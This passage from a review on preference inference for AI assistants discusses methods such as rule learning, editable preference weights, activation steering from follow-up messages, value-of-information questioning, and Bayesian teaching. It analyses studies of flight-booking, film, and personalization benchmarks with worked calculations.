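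Each of these tests used a single invented set of preferences, with a language model playing the user. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR scored 84.0% on familiar kinds of kitchen request and GATE scored 69.5%. On unfamiliar kinds, CLIPR scored 87.3% and GATE 85.3%, not a significant difference. All but one participant agreed that the rules represented their preferences. Outside a study, few people would give feedback on every decision, and without it CLIPR cannot detect when its rules are failing. Like the descriptions in the flight game, rules tend to leave trade-offs unresolved, such as whether to serve a sugary cold drink or a healthier warm one.

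A system can also guard against a bad rule by testing it on new decisions before adopting it. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, give the example of a user who rejects a film by saying "I wanted something from the 90s". Their system, TRACE, recommends several films from the 1990s and adopts that condition as a rule only if none of the user's replies contradicts it. TRACE found a suitable film 73% of the time within 20 recommendations and 86% within 60, while the best results for methods that put the feedback in a prompt were 42% and 48%.

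Testing on new decisions can expose mistakes that past decisions would not reveal, but each test requires another recommendation to the user. Li and colleagues also assume that the user has fixed requirements that every acceptable option must meet. This assumption fits someone who will only watch films from the 1990s better than someone who slightly prefers them.

### Weights that users can edit as sentences

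Numeric weights can represent a slight preference, but users can't easily read them. Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the weights and show them to the user as sentences. A language model lists reasons for choosing each film in many pairs, then groups the reasons into ten dimensions such as emotional depth and humour. The system represents each film as 4,096 numbers and finds a direction in that space for each of the ten dimensions, so it only has to learn ten weights per user.

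After each choice between two films, the system shows the user three inferences, for example that they like films with emotional depth. In one version the user affirms or removes each statement, and in another they correct it on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love". The system then estimates the weights by minimising:

−Σ log σ(±uₜ · θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The vector uₜ is the difference between the first and second options of choice t on the ten dimensions, multiplied by −1 if the user chose the second. The first term fits the weights to the user's choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them toward θ̄, the average of the user's edited statements. A removed statement counts as zero. For example, if the system twice infers a liking for humour with strength 0.8, and the user affirms one statement and removes the other, the average for humour is 0.4 (before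 a final rescaling). A larger μ gives the edited statements more influence relative to the choices.

The researchers tested the method with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices not used for fitting.

| Addition | Compared with | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions | Ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
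| Affirming or removing statements | Named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Correcting statements on a scale | Named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Random directions are a weak comparison. The named dimensions did better on dilemmas than the ten directions along which the options vary most, and about equally well on films, so making the dimensions readable did not reduce accuracy. Editing helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. This early advantage appeared even with the μ and λ used during the experiment, but the figures in the table come from values the researchers chose afterward. They found that the original μ had given the edits too much influence on the dilemmas. A new domain would need its own pilot study to set these values.

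For films, affirming and removing statements did not improve predictions, but participants clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes (p < 0.0001). A user's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it will predict their choices. The same caution applies to the rules that CLIPR participants endorsed.

### Learning from follow-up messages

Users also reveal preferences without being asked, when they reply to an answer with "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, treat such messages as attempts to get a better response. If R(y) is the user's satisfaction with response y to their original request, the assumption is:

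E[R(response after the follow-up) − R(response before it) | the follow-up contains feedback] > 0

The method requires responses to improve on average after feedback, though not every response has to. The improvements must also have something in common across conversations, so that what pleased the user last time will help with a new request.

UPSHIFT never writes the preference down. For each conversation, it records the numbers that represent the first response inside the language model and subtracts them from those for a later response. Averaging these differences over S conversations gives a direction for the user, v, which the system adds to the model's internal activity when it answers a new question:

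v = (1/S) · Σ (h_later − h_first)

new activity = old activity + α · v

Here α sets the strength of the adjustment. If a user keeps asking for missing steps, the changes of topic should largely average out, leaving the shift toward fuller reasoning.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated users based on LinkedIn profiles. Each user had 60 conversations with the assistant. A language model that could see the user's profile then compared responses with and without the adjustment on new topics. The best version raised the smaller assistant from 1364 to 1605 in Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses as in chess. Under the usual Elo formula, this gap corresponds to winning about 80% of the time.

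Much of that gain may have little to do with the individual user. The user's own direction scored only 32 to 72 points higher than other users' directions on the smaller model, and 37 to 105 points higher on the larger one. Ratings from separate comparisons aren't strictly comparable, and this check covered only five target users, but the results suggest that part of each direction represents changes that most of the simulated users wanted.

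The assumption fails when a follow-up is not feedback on the response. "Now do the same for France" moves the task forward, and the difference between the two responses is weak evidence of the user's taste. It can also fail when the model misunderstands the request and makes the response worse. Even when each response improves, the average may be useless. A user who wants shorter emails and longer proofs produces opposite changes, which may cancel out. And if users keep pushing for more confident or flattering responses, the method will learn that too. The user cannot read or edit the direction, and it works only with the model that produced it.

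### When a question is worth asking

A system that remains unsure about a preference can guess or ask. Many systems ask whenever their confidence falls below a threshold, but this ignores how much depends on the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a rule from decision theory instead. Let b(θ) be the probability of each possible set of preferences and U(θ, a) the value of action a to a user with those preferences. The value of acting now is that of the best action on average:

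V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

For each possible answer y to a question q, the system works out what its updated beliefs b_y would be and how well it could then act. The value of the question is the expected improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b)

The system asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise acts.

Suppose a flight assistant can book JetBlue or Delta, and JetBlue costs 100 dollars more. There is a 70% chance that the user would pay up to 200 dollars extra to fly JetBlue, and a 30% chance that they don't care about the carrier. Compared with booking Delta, booking JetBlue leaves the first kind of user 100 dollars better off and the second kind 100 dollars worse off, so its average value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 dollars. If the assistant asks first, it can book JetBlue only for a user who wants it, which is worth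 0.7 × 100 = 70 dollars on average, so asking is worth 70 − 40 = 30 dollars.

| Chance the user values JetBlue | Extra price of JetBlue | Value of acting now | Value after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $100 | $40 | $70 | $30 |
| 95% | $100 | $90 | $95 | $5 |
| 70% | $190 | $0 (book Delta) | $7 | $7 |

If interrupting the user costs the equivalent of 10 dollars, the assistant should ask only in the first case. In the third case it is just as unsure about the user, but JetBlue is so expensive that even someone who likes it would gain only 10 dollars by flying with it. An assistant that asked whenever its confidence fell below a threshold would treat the first and third cases alike.

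Dong and colleagues use a language model to estimate the probabilities and to predict how each kind of user would answer. In a version of the flight game, the assistant saw five of a customer's past choices and could ask questions before predicting the next. With a small penalty per question, GPT-4.1 scored 0.35 after penalties and asked about 1.5 questions on average. Asking a fixed number of questions scored at most 0.32, and stopping at a confidence threshold scored at most 0.22. The rule also adapted to the stakes. In one medical case, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal game, it kept asking questions past the point where a 90% confidence threshold would have stopped with the wrong diagnosis.

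The rule did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In a test that combined the animal and medical tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, although it could have scored 0 by asking nothing. With exact calculations, the rule would have scored at least 0 on average, so the model must have overestimated the value of its questions. Its probabilities were less reliable for medical diagnoses than for animals, which may partly explain the error.

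The calculation also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that would be useful together but not separately. It requires the burden of an interruption and the value of a good decision to be measured in the same units. The researchers set both numbers themselves, but a deployed assistant would have to estimate them for each user, and someone in a hurry may mind a question much more than someone planning a holiday.

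## Does reward inference improve when instructions are understood more accurately?

The listener in the flight model picked the customer's best flight only 74% of the time. To test how much its mistakes harm reward inference, Lin and colleagues reran the inference and skipped the update in every round where the listener had picked the wrong flight. After six utterances, the full model's held-out accuracy was 6 percentage points higher than that of the model that used only the wording, compared with about 2 points higher without the skipping.

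The paper concludes that its method would benefit from a better instruction follower. This is probably right, but the test is only indirect evidence because no better instruction follower was built.

### What skipping the errors changes

Lin and colleagues had to know which flight was best under the customer's true weights in order to tell when the listener was wrong. No real system could use the same filter, because those weights are what it is trying to infer. The result is therefore an estimate of how much damage the errors do.

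The estimate could be too low, because skipping a misunderstood round removes the mistake without supplying the right answer. With a listener that is 74% accurate, the assistant learns from only four or five of the six rounds on average. A more accurate listener would have learned something from the skipped rounds too.

It could also be too high, because listeners tend to fail on vague sentences such as "anything but american". The rounds that remain probably have clearer wording, which makes preferences easier to infer even if the listener is no better. Simulations by Abi Nader and colleagues, who combine steering corrections with spoken remarks, show how large this effect can be. They used GPT-4o to interpret six ways of telling a car to avoid traffic cones, so only the wording differed. The error in the learned weights was 0.277 after "Be careful" and 40% lower, at 0.167, after "Steer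 clear of the cone".

Lin and colleagues also don't say whether they skipped the same rounds for the wording-only model. If they kept those rounds, some of the gain may come from removing confusing sentences from one model's evidence but not the other's. If they skipped them, the comparison is fairer but covers only the clearer rounds.

The sample was also small. Fewer than 25 of the 91 evaluation games reached six utterances, because a game got that far only if the assistant needed a new description in every round. The researchers report no margin of error for this test. Their overall accuracies have standard errors of about 1 point, and with so few games the standard error would be roughly three times as large. Comparing two models on the same games reduces the uncertainty, but a change of 4 points could still be due in large part to chance.

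The same data would allow a cleaner test. The researchers know which flight each customer wanted, so they could give the model the correct flight in every round and keep the wording model unchanged. They could then repeat the test with several listeners of different accuracy to measure how much each gain in accuracy improves reward inference.

### Why a better listener should help

Suppose the assistant is comparing the customer's true reward function with one rival, and the two favour different flights on the current list. The listener gives a probability of 0.74 to the flight it picks and 0.13 to each of the others. When it picks the right flight, the odds move toward the truth by a factor of 0.74/0.13, or 5.7. In 13% of rounds it picks the rival's flight, and the odds move just as far the wrong way. In the remaining 13% it picks the third flight, which favours neither. Taking logarithms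 lets us add up the evidence from different rounds, and the average per round is:

(0.74 − 0.13) · ln(0.74 / 0.13) = 1.06 nats

One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table repeats the calculation for other listeners.

| Listener's accuracy | Probability given to each other flight | Factor when right | Average evidence per round | Rounds to reach 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2 | 0.17 nats | 27 |
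| 74% | 0.13 | 5.7 | 1.06 nats | 4.3 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 18 | 2.46 nats | 1.9 |

Raising the listener's accuracy from 74% to 90% more than doubles the evidence, because the listener makes fewer mistakes and the assistant can give each correct pick more weight.

This calculation assumes that the listener is calibrated, meaning that it is right 74% of the time when it assigns a probability of 0.74. It also assumes that errors are split evenly between the other two flights, that all three flights are equally easy to describe, and that mistakes in different rounds are independent. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because a listener that misunderstands a customer's way of talking once will probably do so again.

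The table also counts only the rounds in which the two reward functions favour different flights, since a request can't distinguish them otherwise. A randomly chosen rival would favour a different flight from the true reward function in about four rounds out of six. But the rivals that are hardest to rule out have weights close to the true ones, so they usually favour the same flight.

The full flight model benefits less from a better listener than the table suggests, because it gives equal weight to the possibility that the customer was describing their tastes. In the earlier example, asking for "the JetBlue flight" when it was the most expensive favoured a customer who likes expensive flights over one who likes cheap ones by 7 to 1, assuming the assistant knew which flight the customer meant. With the other numbers unchanged, the odds would be 4.9 to 1 for a listener that is right 90% of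 the time and 3.1 to 1 for one that is right 74% of the time. This may be one reason removing all the listener's errors raised held-out accuracy by only a few points.

### When the listener is confident and wrong

Averages hide the effect of a single bad mistake. Suppose the assistant infers the reward only from the requested flight, and the listener gives a probability of 0.99 to the rival's flight and 0.005 to each of the others. The odds move against the truth by a factor of 198, or 5.3 nats. A listener with 74% accuracy would need five average rounds to undo this.

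The same mistake does less harm in the full model. With the numbers from the JetBlue example, it moves the odds by a factor of only 6.7, because the model includes the possibility that the customer was not pointing to a flight at all. The mixture also reduces the benefit of a good listener.

If the listener is equally overconfident in every round and the assistant uses only the requested flights, the assistant would still rank reward functions in the same order, since every round is exaggerated by the same amount. But its probabilities would be too extreme, so it might book a flight when it should have asked a question.

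Abi Nader and colleagues' confidence weighting works only if the language model's confidence is meaningful, which they assume. They leave testing the effect of wrong confidence scores to future work.

### What a perfect listener could not learn

An assistant can also learn only a limited amount from the flights a customer asks for. A choice among three options gives at most log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of information, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Six choices give at most 9.5 bits. The customer's eight weights can each take five values, so identifying all of them takes 8 · log₂ 5, or 18.6, bits.

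Six choices can divide the 390,625 possible sets of weights into at most 729 groups, averaging 536 sets each. Some of these sets always lead to the same bookings. For example, adding the same amount to all four airline weights changes nothing. But leaving out such duplicates only reduces the total to about 17.8 bits.

A listener that is 74% accurate is far below this limit. Under the table's assumptions, it provides about 0.50 bits per round, and a 90% accurate listener provides 1.02. A perfect listener could therefore give the assistant up to three times as much information as the current one, but still only about half of what the assistant would need to identify every weight.

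The assistant can book well without knowing every weight. Lin and colleagues calculated that knowing four weights exactly, which takes 9.3 bits, would give a held-out accuracy of 64.7%. The same number of bits from the user's choices might give higher accuracy, since choices reveal the combinations of weights that decide between flights.

In practice, six choices will also provide less than 9.5 bits, because a choice gives the full 1.58 bits only if the assistant considered all three flights equally likely beforehand. If it was already 90% sure which flight the customer would want, and split the remaining 10% evenly between the other two, even a perfectly understood request would provide only 0.57 bits on average. Perfect understanding therefore becomes less valuable as the assistant gets to know the customer.

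The click that Lin and colleagues suggested adding would identify the flight a user meant as accurately as a perfect listener, without a language model. It would identify the flight even when the request fits more than one.

Even when clicks are available, better language understanding can help by extracting more from the wording. The 1.58-bit limit does not apply to wording, because a customer can mention several features in one sentence, including some that don't affect the current choice. The skipping test did not measure this potential gain, since it only removed rounds where the listener picked the wrong flight.

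### Varying how well a system interprets language

No study appears to have changed only a listener's accuracy and measured the effect on the inferred rewards. The closest is Hwang and colleagues' work on the mug-carrying robot arm, in which a language model lists the scene measurements that matter for a command.

In a test with a real robot, the researchers compared the language model's lists with correct ones based on the true preferences. They measured regret, here the reward lost on a single choice of path. Regret was 44.8% lower than under Fu and colleagues' earlier method with the language model's lists, and 59.4% lower with the correct ones. Correcting the lists would therefore have removed about a quarter of the remaining regret.

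This is good evidence that more accurate interpretation leads to better rewards, but it concerns identifying relevant features rather than the requested action. The correct lists also came from the true preferences, so they may be more accurate than anything a listener could infer from the command.

The benefit also depended on how the system used the lists. In simulations, another version deleted every measurement that the list left out. It beat Fu and colleagues' method when the lists were correct but did poorly with the language model's lists, especially with more demonstrations. The main version, which only penalizes the reward model for using those measurements, performed well with imperfect lists, probably because demonstrations can outweigh a penalty but can't restore deleted information. A system that treats its interpretation of an instruction as provisional therefore has less to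 gain from understanding the instruction more accurately.

Hwang and colleagues also tested vague commands with and without using GPT-5 to clarify them first. Clarifying the commands improved the rewards inferred for new preferences with all three methods. Both conditions used the same commands and demonstrations, so this comparison comes closer to testing the effect of understanding instructions more accurately. However, GPT-5 clarified the commands five times, and the researchers trained on the most accurate set, which they could identify only because they knew the right answers.

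Another approach is to replace the whole language model. *MAPLE* (2024) compares several models that infer preference weights from language feedback, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did best. They may have understood the feedback better, but stronger models may also know more about what people usually want. Some instructions also led to badly wrong weights, which an average score can hide.

A system's knowledge of the situation can matter as much as its skill with language. In the driving study by Abi Nader and colleagues, a participant mispronounced "cone" as "coin", and the system interpreted the word correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coin. In simulations, the learned weights were much less accurate when the language model was given a remark without the driver's steering correction. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better understanding, because the correction is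 itself evidence of what the driver wants.

Peng and colleagues tested perfect feedback only on a mushroom task and GPT-4's interpretations only on a flight task, so their results don't show how much GPT-4's mistakes worsen reward inference.

### Errors in demonstrations and preference labels

Researchers have studied the effect of modelling errors more directly for demonstrations. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how accurate a model of human behaviour must be for the inferred reward to be accurate. The flight model's listener is part of such a model, because the assistant uses it to predict which words a customer would choose.

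They first prove a discouraging result. When actions are continuous, a very small error in the model can produce a very large error in the reward. But their proof uses an artificial person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. Under a stricter condition, they prove that:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) · D

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, which is zero when the two match. The condition requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward as the weights change, by at least an amount set by c. Roughly, if increasing a weight makes an action less likely, increasing it further can't make the action more likely again.

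Hong and colleagues also tested this with demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. The researchers started with a model of a near-perfect player and gradually made it more like the real ones. As they did, their estimate of where the players were trying to land improved. This kind of experiment is missing for language.

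The guarantee does not cover the flight model as Lin and colleagues built it. They assume that customers always ask for their best flight, so small changes in the weights do not affect the action term unless a different flight becomes best. The term therefore lacks the curvature that the proof requires. Even where the guarantee applies, it only limits the size of the error, so a better model could give a slightly worse estimate.

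Studies of reward models trained on human comparisons suggest that moderate errors can be tolerable. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the training labels with random ones reduced accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 84.3% to 80.4%, and replacing half reduced it to 75.7%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that performance falls faster as noise increases. Adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

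Reward models might tolerate an error rate of 26% because they learn from large sets of comparisons, in which random mistakes tend to cancel out. A listener that is wrong that often could be a bigger problem for the flight assistant, which has at most six utterances from each customer, so one or two mistakes can make up much of its evidence. Systematic errors, such as always misunderstanding the same phrase, would not cancel out in either case.

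Accuracy can also understate the damage. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 10% of the training pairs reduced a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the gap between its scores for better and worse responses shrank more noticeably. Held-out accuracy in the flight game has the same weakness because it counts only which flight ranks first. A better listener could therefore make an assistant's probabilities more reliable and help it decide when to ask before booking, even if held-out accuracy hardly changed.

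## Are models trained to follow instructions good at inferring a user's preferences?

Most chatbots are built on instruction-tuned models, which developers train on requests paired with good responses. This training rewards doing what the user asks but doesn't directly reward working out what the user values. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether instruction-tuned models can do both, using a simplified version of Lin and colleagues' flight game. Most of the models improved little after the first choice they saw a user make, and models without instruction tuning did no better.

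### Five rounds of flight choices

In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights and recommends one. The simulated user then says which flight they wanted. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. Each user gives each feature one of the five weights used in the original game. Leaving out the user who is indifferent to everything gives 5⁴ − 1, or 624, possible users. After every round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers.

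The users in this experiment reveal their preferences only through their choices. A typical reply is "I prefer Flight 2", which gives no information about the user beyond that choice. The experiment therefore tests inverse reinforcement learning through a chat window, without the informative wording found in Lin and colleagues' game.

With so few possible users, the researchers could calculate exactly what an ideal assistant would infer. Their Bayesian Assistant starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely, then updates after each choice:

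P(θ | choice) ∝ 1[the chosen flight is the best one under θ] · P(θ)

The term in brackets is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so each choice eliminates every user who would have chosen differently. The assistant averages the weights of the remaining users and recommends the flight with the highest reward under that average. Even this assistant makes mistakes, because five choices among three flights provide at most 7.9 bits of information, and telling 624 users apart requires about 9.3 bits.

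The table shows accuracy on the new sets of flights for all but the human participants. They took the assistant's role for 48 of the users, and their scores come from the five rounds.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
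| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Gemma 2 9B, the model that Qiu and colleagues studied most closely, did not measurably improve after seeing four more choices. Giving it 30 rounds instead of five made no difference (37% accuracy), and asking it to think step by step barely helped (39%). But Gemma is a small model from 2024, so its results shouldn't be generalized to all models. Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose 13 percentage points between the first round and the last, more than the human participants' did, but only to the level that the Bayesian Assistant reached after a single choice.

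### The same model without instruction tuning

Qiu and colleagues also tested Gemma's base model, which has not been instruction-tuned, to see what instruction tuning contributes. A base model only continues text and is poorly suited to conversation, so the researchers gave it transcripts of earlier rounds in which the assistant had always recommended the right flight. The base and instruction-tuned models both scored 36% with such transcripts, and the instruction-tuned model scored 37% in a live exchange. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 gave similar results.

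This is good evidence that instruction tuning did not teach these models to infer preferences from choices. It is much weaker evidence that tuning makes no difference, because both versions of Gemma scored so close to chance that the test could hardly have detected any harm, and a benefit might appear only in a more capable model.

On a second measure, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored higher than the base model, but mostly because the two were tested in different formats. The researchers asked each model questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?", converted its ratings into weights, and used those to calculate the best flight. This method was right 48% of the time with the instruction-tuned model in a live exchange, and 36% of the time with the base model, which worked from transcripts. When the instruction-tuned model also worked from transcripts,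 the method was right only 39% of the time.

The live exchange does show that Gemma's ratings contained information that its recommendations did not use, since recommendations calculated from the ratings were right 48% of the time, against 37% for its own. In another test, the researchers added the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user to the prompt, so Gemma did not have to infer them. The accuracy of recommendations calculated from its ratings rose to 62%, but its own recommendations were still right only 38% of the time. The prompt listed a probability for every possible rating of every feature, which is harder to use than a sentence like "I prefer cheap flights", and Qiu and colleagues accept that another format might have worked better. Still, poor inference alone does not explain Gemma's 37%, because its accuracy was about the same when it was given the Bayesian Assistant's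 conclusions.

### Training on an ideal assistant's guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small instruction-tuned models on examples of the game, using ten five-round conversations for each of the 624 users. In one version, which they call oracle teaching, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, Bayesian teaching, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds.

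The wrong guesses were better training data than the right answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy after five rounds, on flights and on two tasks not in its training data.

| Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Oracle teaching | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian teaching | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Upper reference | 81% | 81% | 84% |

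The upper reference for flights and hotels is the Bayesian Assistant. For shopping, where nobody could list all the possible preferences, it is a copy of Gemma trained on the shopping task itself. Results for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B followed the same order on all three tasks, though the difference between the two kinds of teaching was not significant for Qwen on shopping.

An example suggests why training on correct answers teaches a model less than training on best guesses. Suppose a user's first choice is both the cheapest flight and the shortest. A user who cares about price and one who cares about time would both choose it, but they may want different flights in the second round. Oracle teaching would then pair two identical conversations with different recommendations, and nothing in the conversations would explain the difference. Bayesian teaching would pair both with the same recommendation,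 the best guess given what the assistant could know, so every example shows how to get from the evidence to a recommendation.

The researchers ruled out two simpler explanations. One was that occasional mistakes might prevent a model from memorising its training data, but Gemma's accuracy fell to 45% when they made the oracle recommend a random wrong flight 40% of the time. The other was that the Bayesian Assistant might have passed on a correct assumption about which preferences are common, but Gemma still reached 66% after learning from an assistant whose starting assumptions were the opposite of Gemma's, such as that users like expensive flights.

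Learning to describe a user's preferences did not fully teach Gemma to act on them. After Gemma was trained only to state the preference weights that the Bayesian Assistant calculated as most likely, recommendations calculated from Gemma's ratings were right 79% of the time, but its own recommendations were right only 55%. After training on both the weights and the recommendations, the scores were 79% and 78%, respectively.

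Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extend this kind of training to problems that nobody has to model by hand. A language model writes a scenario, such as a series of matches between players of unknown strength, along with a small program that represents it. Running the program gives a probability for each possible answer, and training minimises:

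−Σ pₖ · log p̂ₖ

Here pₖ is the program's probability for answer k and p̂ₖ is the trained model's. The model therefore learns how uncertain it should be, whereas Bayesian teaching shows it only the best guess. Training on the full distribution worked better than training on its average alone. It also improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of scenario and on seven other benchmarks, one of them from Qiu and colleagues' work. The quality of the targets depends on how well the programs model their scenarios, and a tennis ladder is easier to model than a person's tastes.

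### Human users and common tastes

For a more realistic test, Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to rate their own preferences and then choose a flight from each of five sets. The original models, without the extra training, did surprisingly well from the start but did not improve as they saw more of a person's choices. The trained models did improve, and those trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses still did better than those trained on correct answers. They overtook the original models only in some model families.

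The untrained models probably did well because their initial assumptions were already fairly close to what people like. Most participants preferred cheaper flights, whereas the simulated users were as likely to prefer expensive ones. When the researchers kept only the simulated users whose preferences matched those of a participant, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%. A test on users with typical preferences can therefore make an assistant seem to have learned about them when it has only guessed what most people want. Those guesses would be less accurate for users with unusual preferences, and untrained Gemma's accuracy did fall as a simulated user's preferences moved away from its initial assumptions.

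The participants' choices matched the preferences they had just reported only 60% of the time, even though the researchers had asked them to be consistent. Some of the mismatches came from inattention or a change of mind, but the rating scale may also have contributed, because ratings leave trade-offs as unclear as the descriptions in the original game did.

Inconsistent choices especially hurt the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy, because it never reconsiders preferences it has ruled out. Models trained to imitate it were more accurate with the human users than the Bayesian Assistant was. In simulations, the trained Gemma also did better when users chose the wrong flight between 10% and 60% of the time. An assistant that used the Boltzmann formula would be less affected by mistakes, and might have done as well as the trained models.

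### Information a model holds but does not use

Gemma's two trained versions differ in how well they recommend flights, but accuracy alone can't show whether this is because they infer different things about the user or because they use what they infer differently. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* examines the internals of the same two models. In the last round, the version trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses matched that assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers.

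The researchers estimated what each model had inferred about the user's weights using linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a quantity from the numbers inside a model. They then calculated the best flight from those estimates instead of letting the model choose.

| Training | Model's own recommendations | Calculated from the probes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle teaching | 69% | 78% | +9 points |
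| Bayesian teaching | 84% | 86% | +2 points |

The model trained on correct answers had information about the user that it did not use in its recommendations. Its estimates were also worse, since even perfect use of them would have given 78% agreement rather than 86%. By these figures, about half of the 15-point gap between the two models comes from what they inferred and half from how they used it. The split is approximate because a probe may miss information that is spread across many parts of a model.

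Probes can also find information that has no influence on a model's behaviour, so the researchers altered the internal numbers to resemble those for a user with a strong preference, such as for early departures. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. A model that ignored the change would score about 0.5. The model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses scored 0.77 and the other scored 0.52. Copying such a preference from the first model into the second raised the second's score only to 0.61, so better information helped, but the second model still used it less well than the first.

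A similar gap appears in models with no special training. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models on a series of film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types. After each rating, the models had to identify the user's type and predict the user's rating of another film. Neutral labels replaced the titles and genres so that the models could not rely on what they knew about particular films. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their rating predictions. Telling a model to assume the type it had just picked sometimes helped.

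The seven models were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 3 to 70 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest systems available in 2026. The researchers also read each answer from the probabilities of the answer letters, which gave the models no chance to reason before predicting a rating. The lack of reasoning may matter a good deal in a task that depends on applying something the model has already worked out.

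### Stated and implied preferences

Inferring preferences from conversations is easier in one respect than inferring them from choices, since the user may say what they like. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 preferences and paired each with a later request to which a standard answer would go against the preference. For example, a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers inserted unrelated conversation between the preference and the request.

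Each preference appears in three forms. In the first, the user states it in one sentence. In the second, the user accepts or rejects options the assistant offers, which resembles the flight game. In the third, the user mentions it in one sentence of a longer conversation about something else.

Even the plainly stated preferences had little effect on the answers. The next table shows how often three of the strongest models of the time followed a stated preference when recommending restaurants, with and without a one-sentence reminder to consider what the user had said earlier.

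| Model | After 10 turns | With reminder | After 300 turns | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, the reminder raised Gemini's score from 7% to 91%, so the model must have been able to find and understand the preference but didn't apply it without the reminder. This looks like the same problem as Gemma's unused ratings. Instruction tuning may contribute to it by rewarding models for answering the latest request, though the study did not test that. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, which suggests that they could not find the preference in about 100,000 tokens. All three models are now old, and the failures over long conversations are probably more typical of models from 2024 than of current ones.

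Zhao and colleagues compared the three forms of expression using six other models, all given the reminder. Implied preferences were harder to follow than stated ones, even in short conversations. Claude and Llama models had more trouble with preferences mentioned in passing, while Mistral models had more trouble with preferences that users revealed by accepting and rejecting options.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, express users' preferences in four ways, from a direct statement to a series of conversations in which the user describes experiences but never says what they prefer. For example, the user might be willing to try something in one conversation and complain about it in another. Scores for open-ended answers fell as the preferences became less explicit. They fell most for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, the best models in the test. The other models' scores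 may have changed less only because those models made little use of the user's preferences in any form.

The researchers also asked about preferences that the user had never expressed but that followed from those they had expressed. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics would probably also like eco-friendly cleaning products. These questions come close to testing reward inference. All the models did worse on them than on questions about the original preferences. A reminder helped, and most models then scored higher on the new preferences than they had on the original ones without a reminder. GPT-5 still scored lower.

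These results come from a single run with invented users, and another language model graded the answers. The multiple-choice scores can also be misleading. Models did much better when comparing four options than when judging one by itself, probably because the right answer often stood out. For example, if a user dislikes seafood, three of the options may be seafood dishes, so a model can pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the user.

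People who use chatbots as tools may never discuss their preferences. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) created conversations for 1,000 invented users, in which a person might ask for help with an email that mentions what they like to eat. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, later chose or wrote the personalised answer only 37% to 48% of the time. Guessing would give 25% on the multiple-choice questions. The models were less accurate when a preference went against the stereotype for the user's background, had changed over time, or belonged to another person mentioned in the conversation. As with the human flight customers, the models seem to have relied partly on what people of a given kind usually want.

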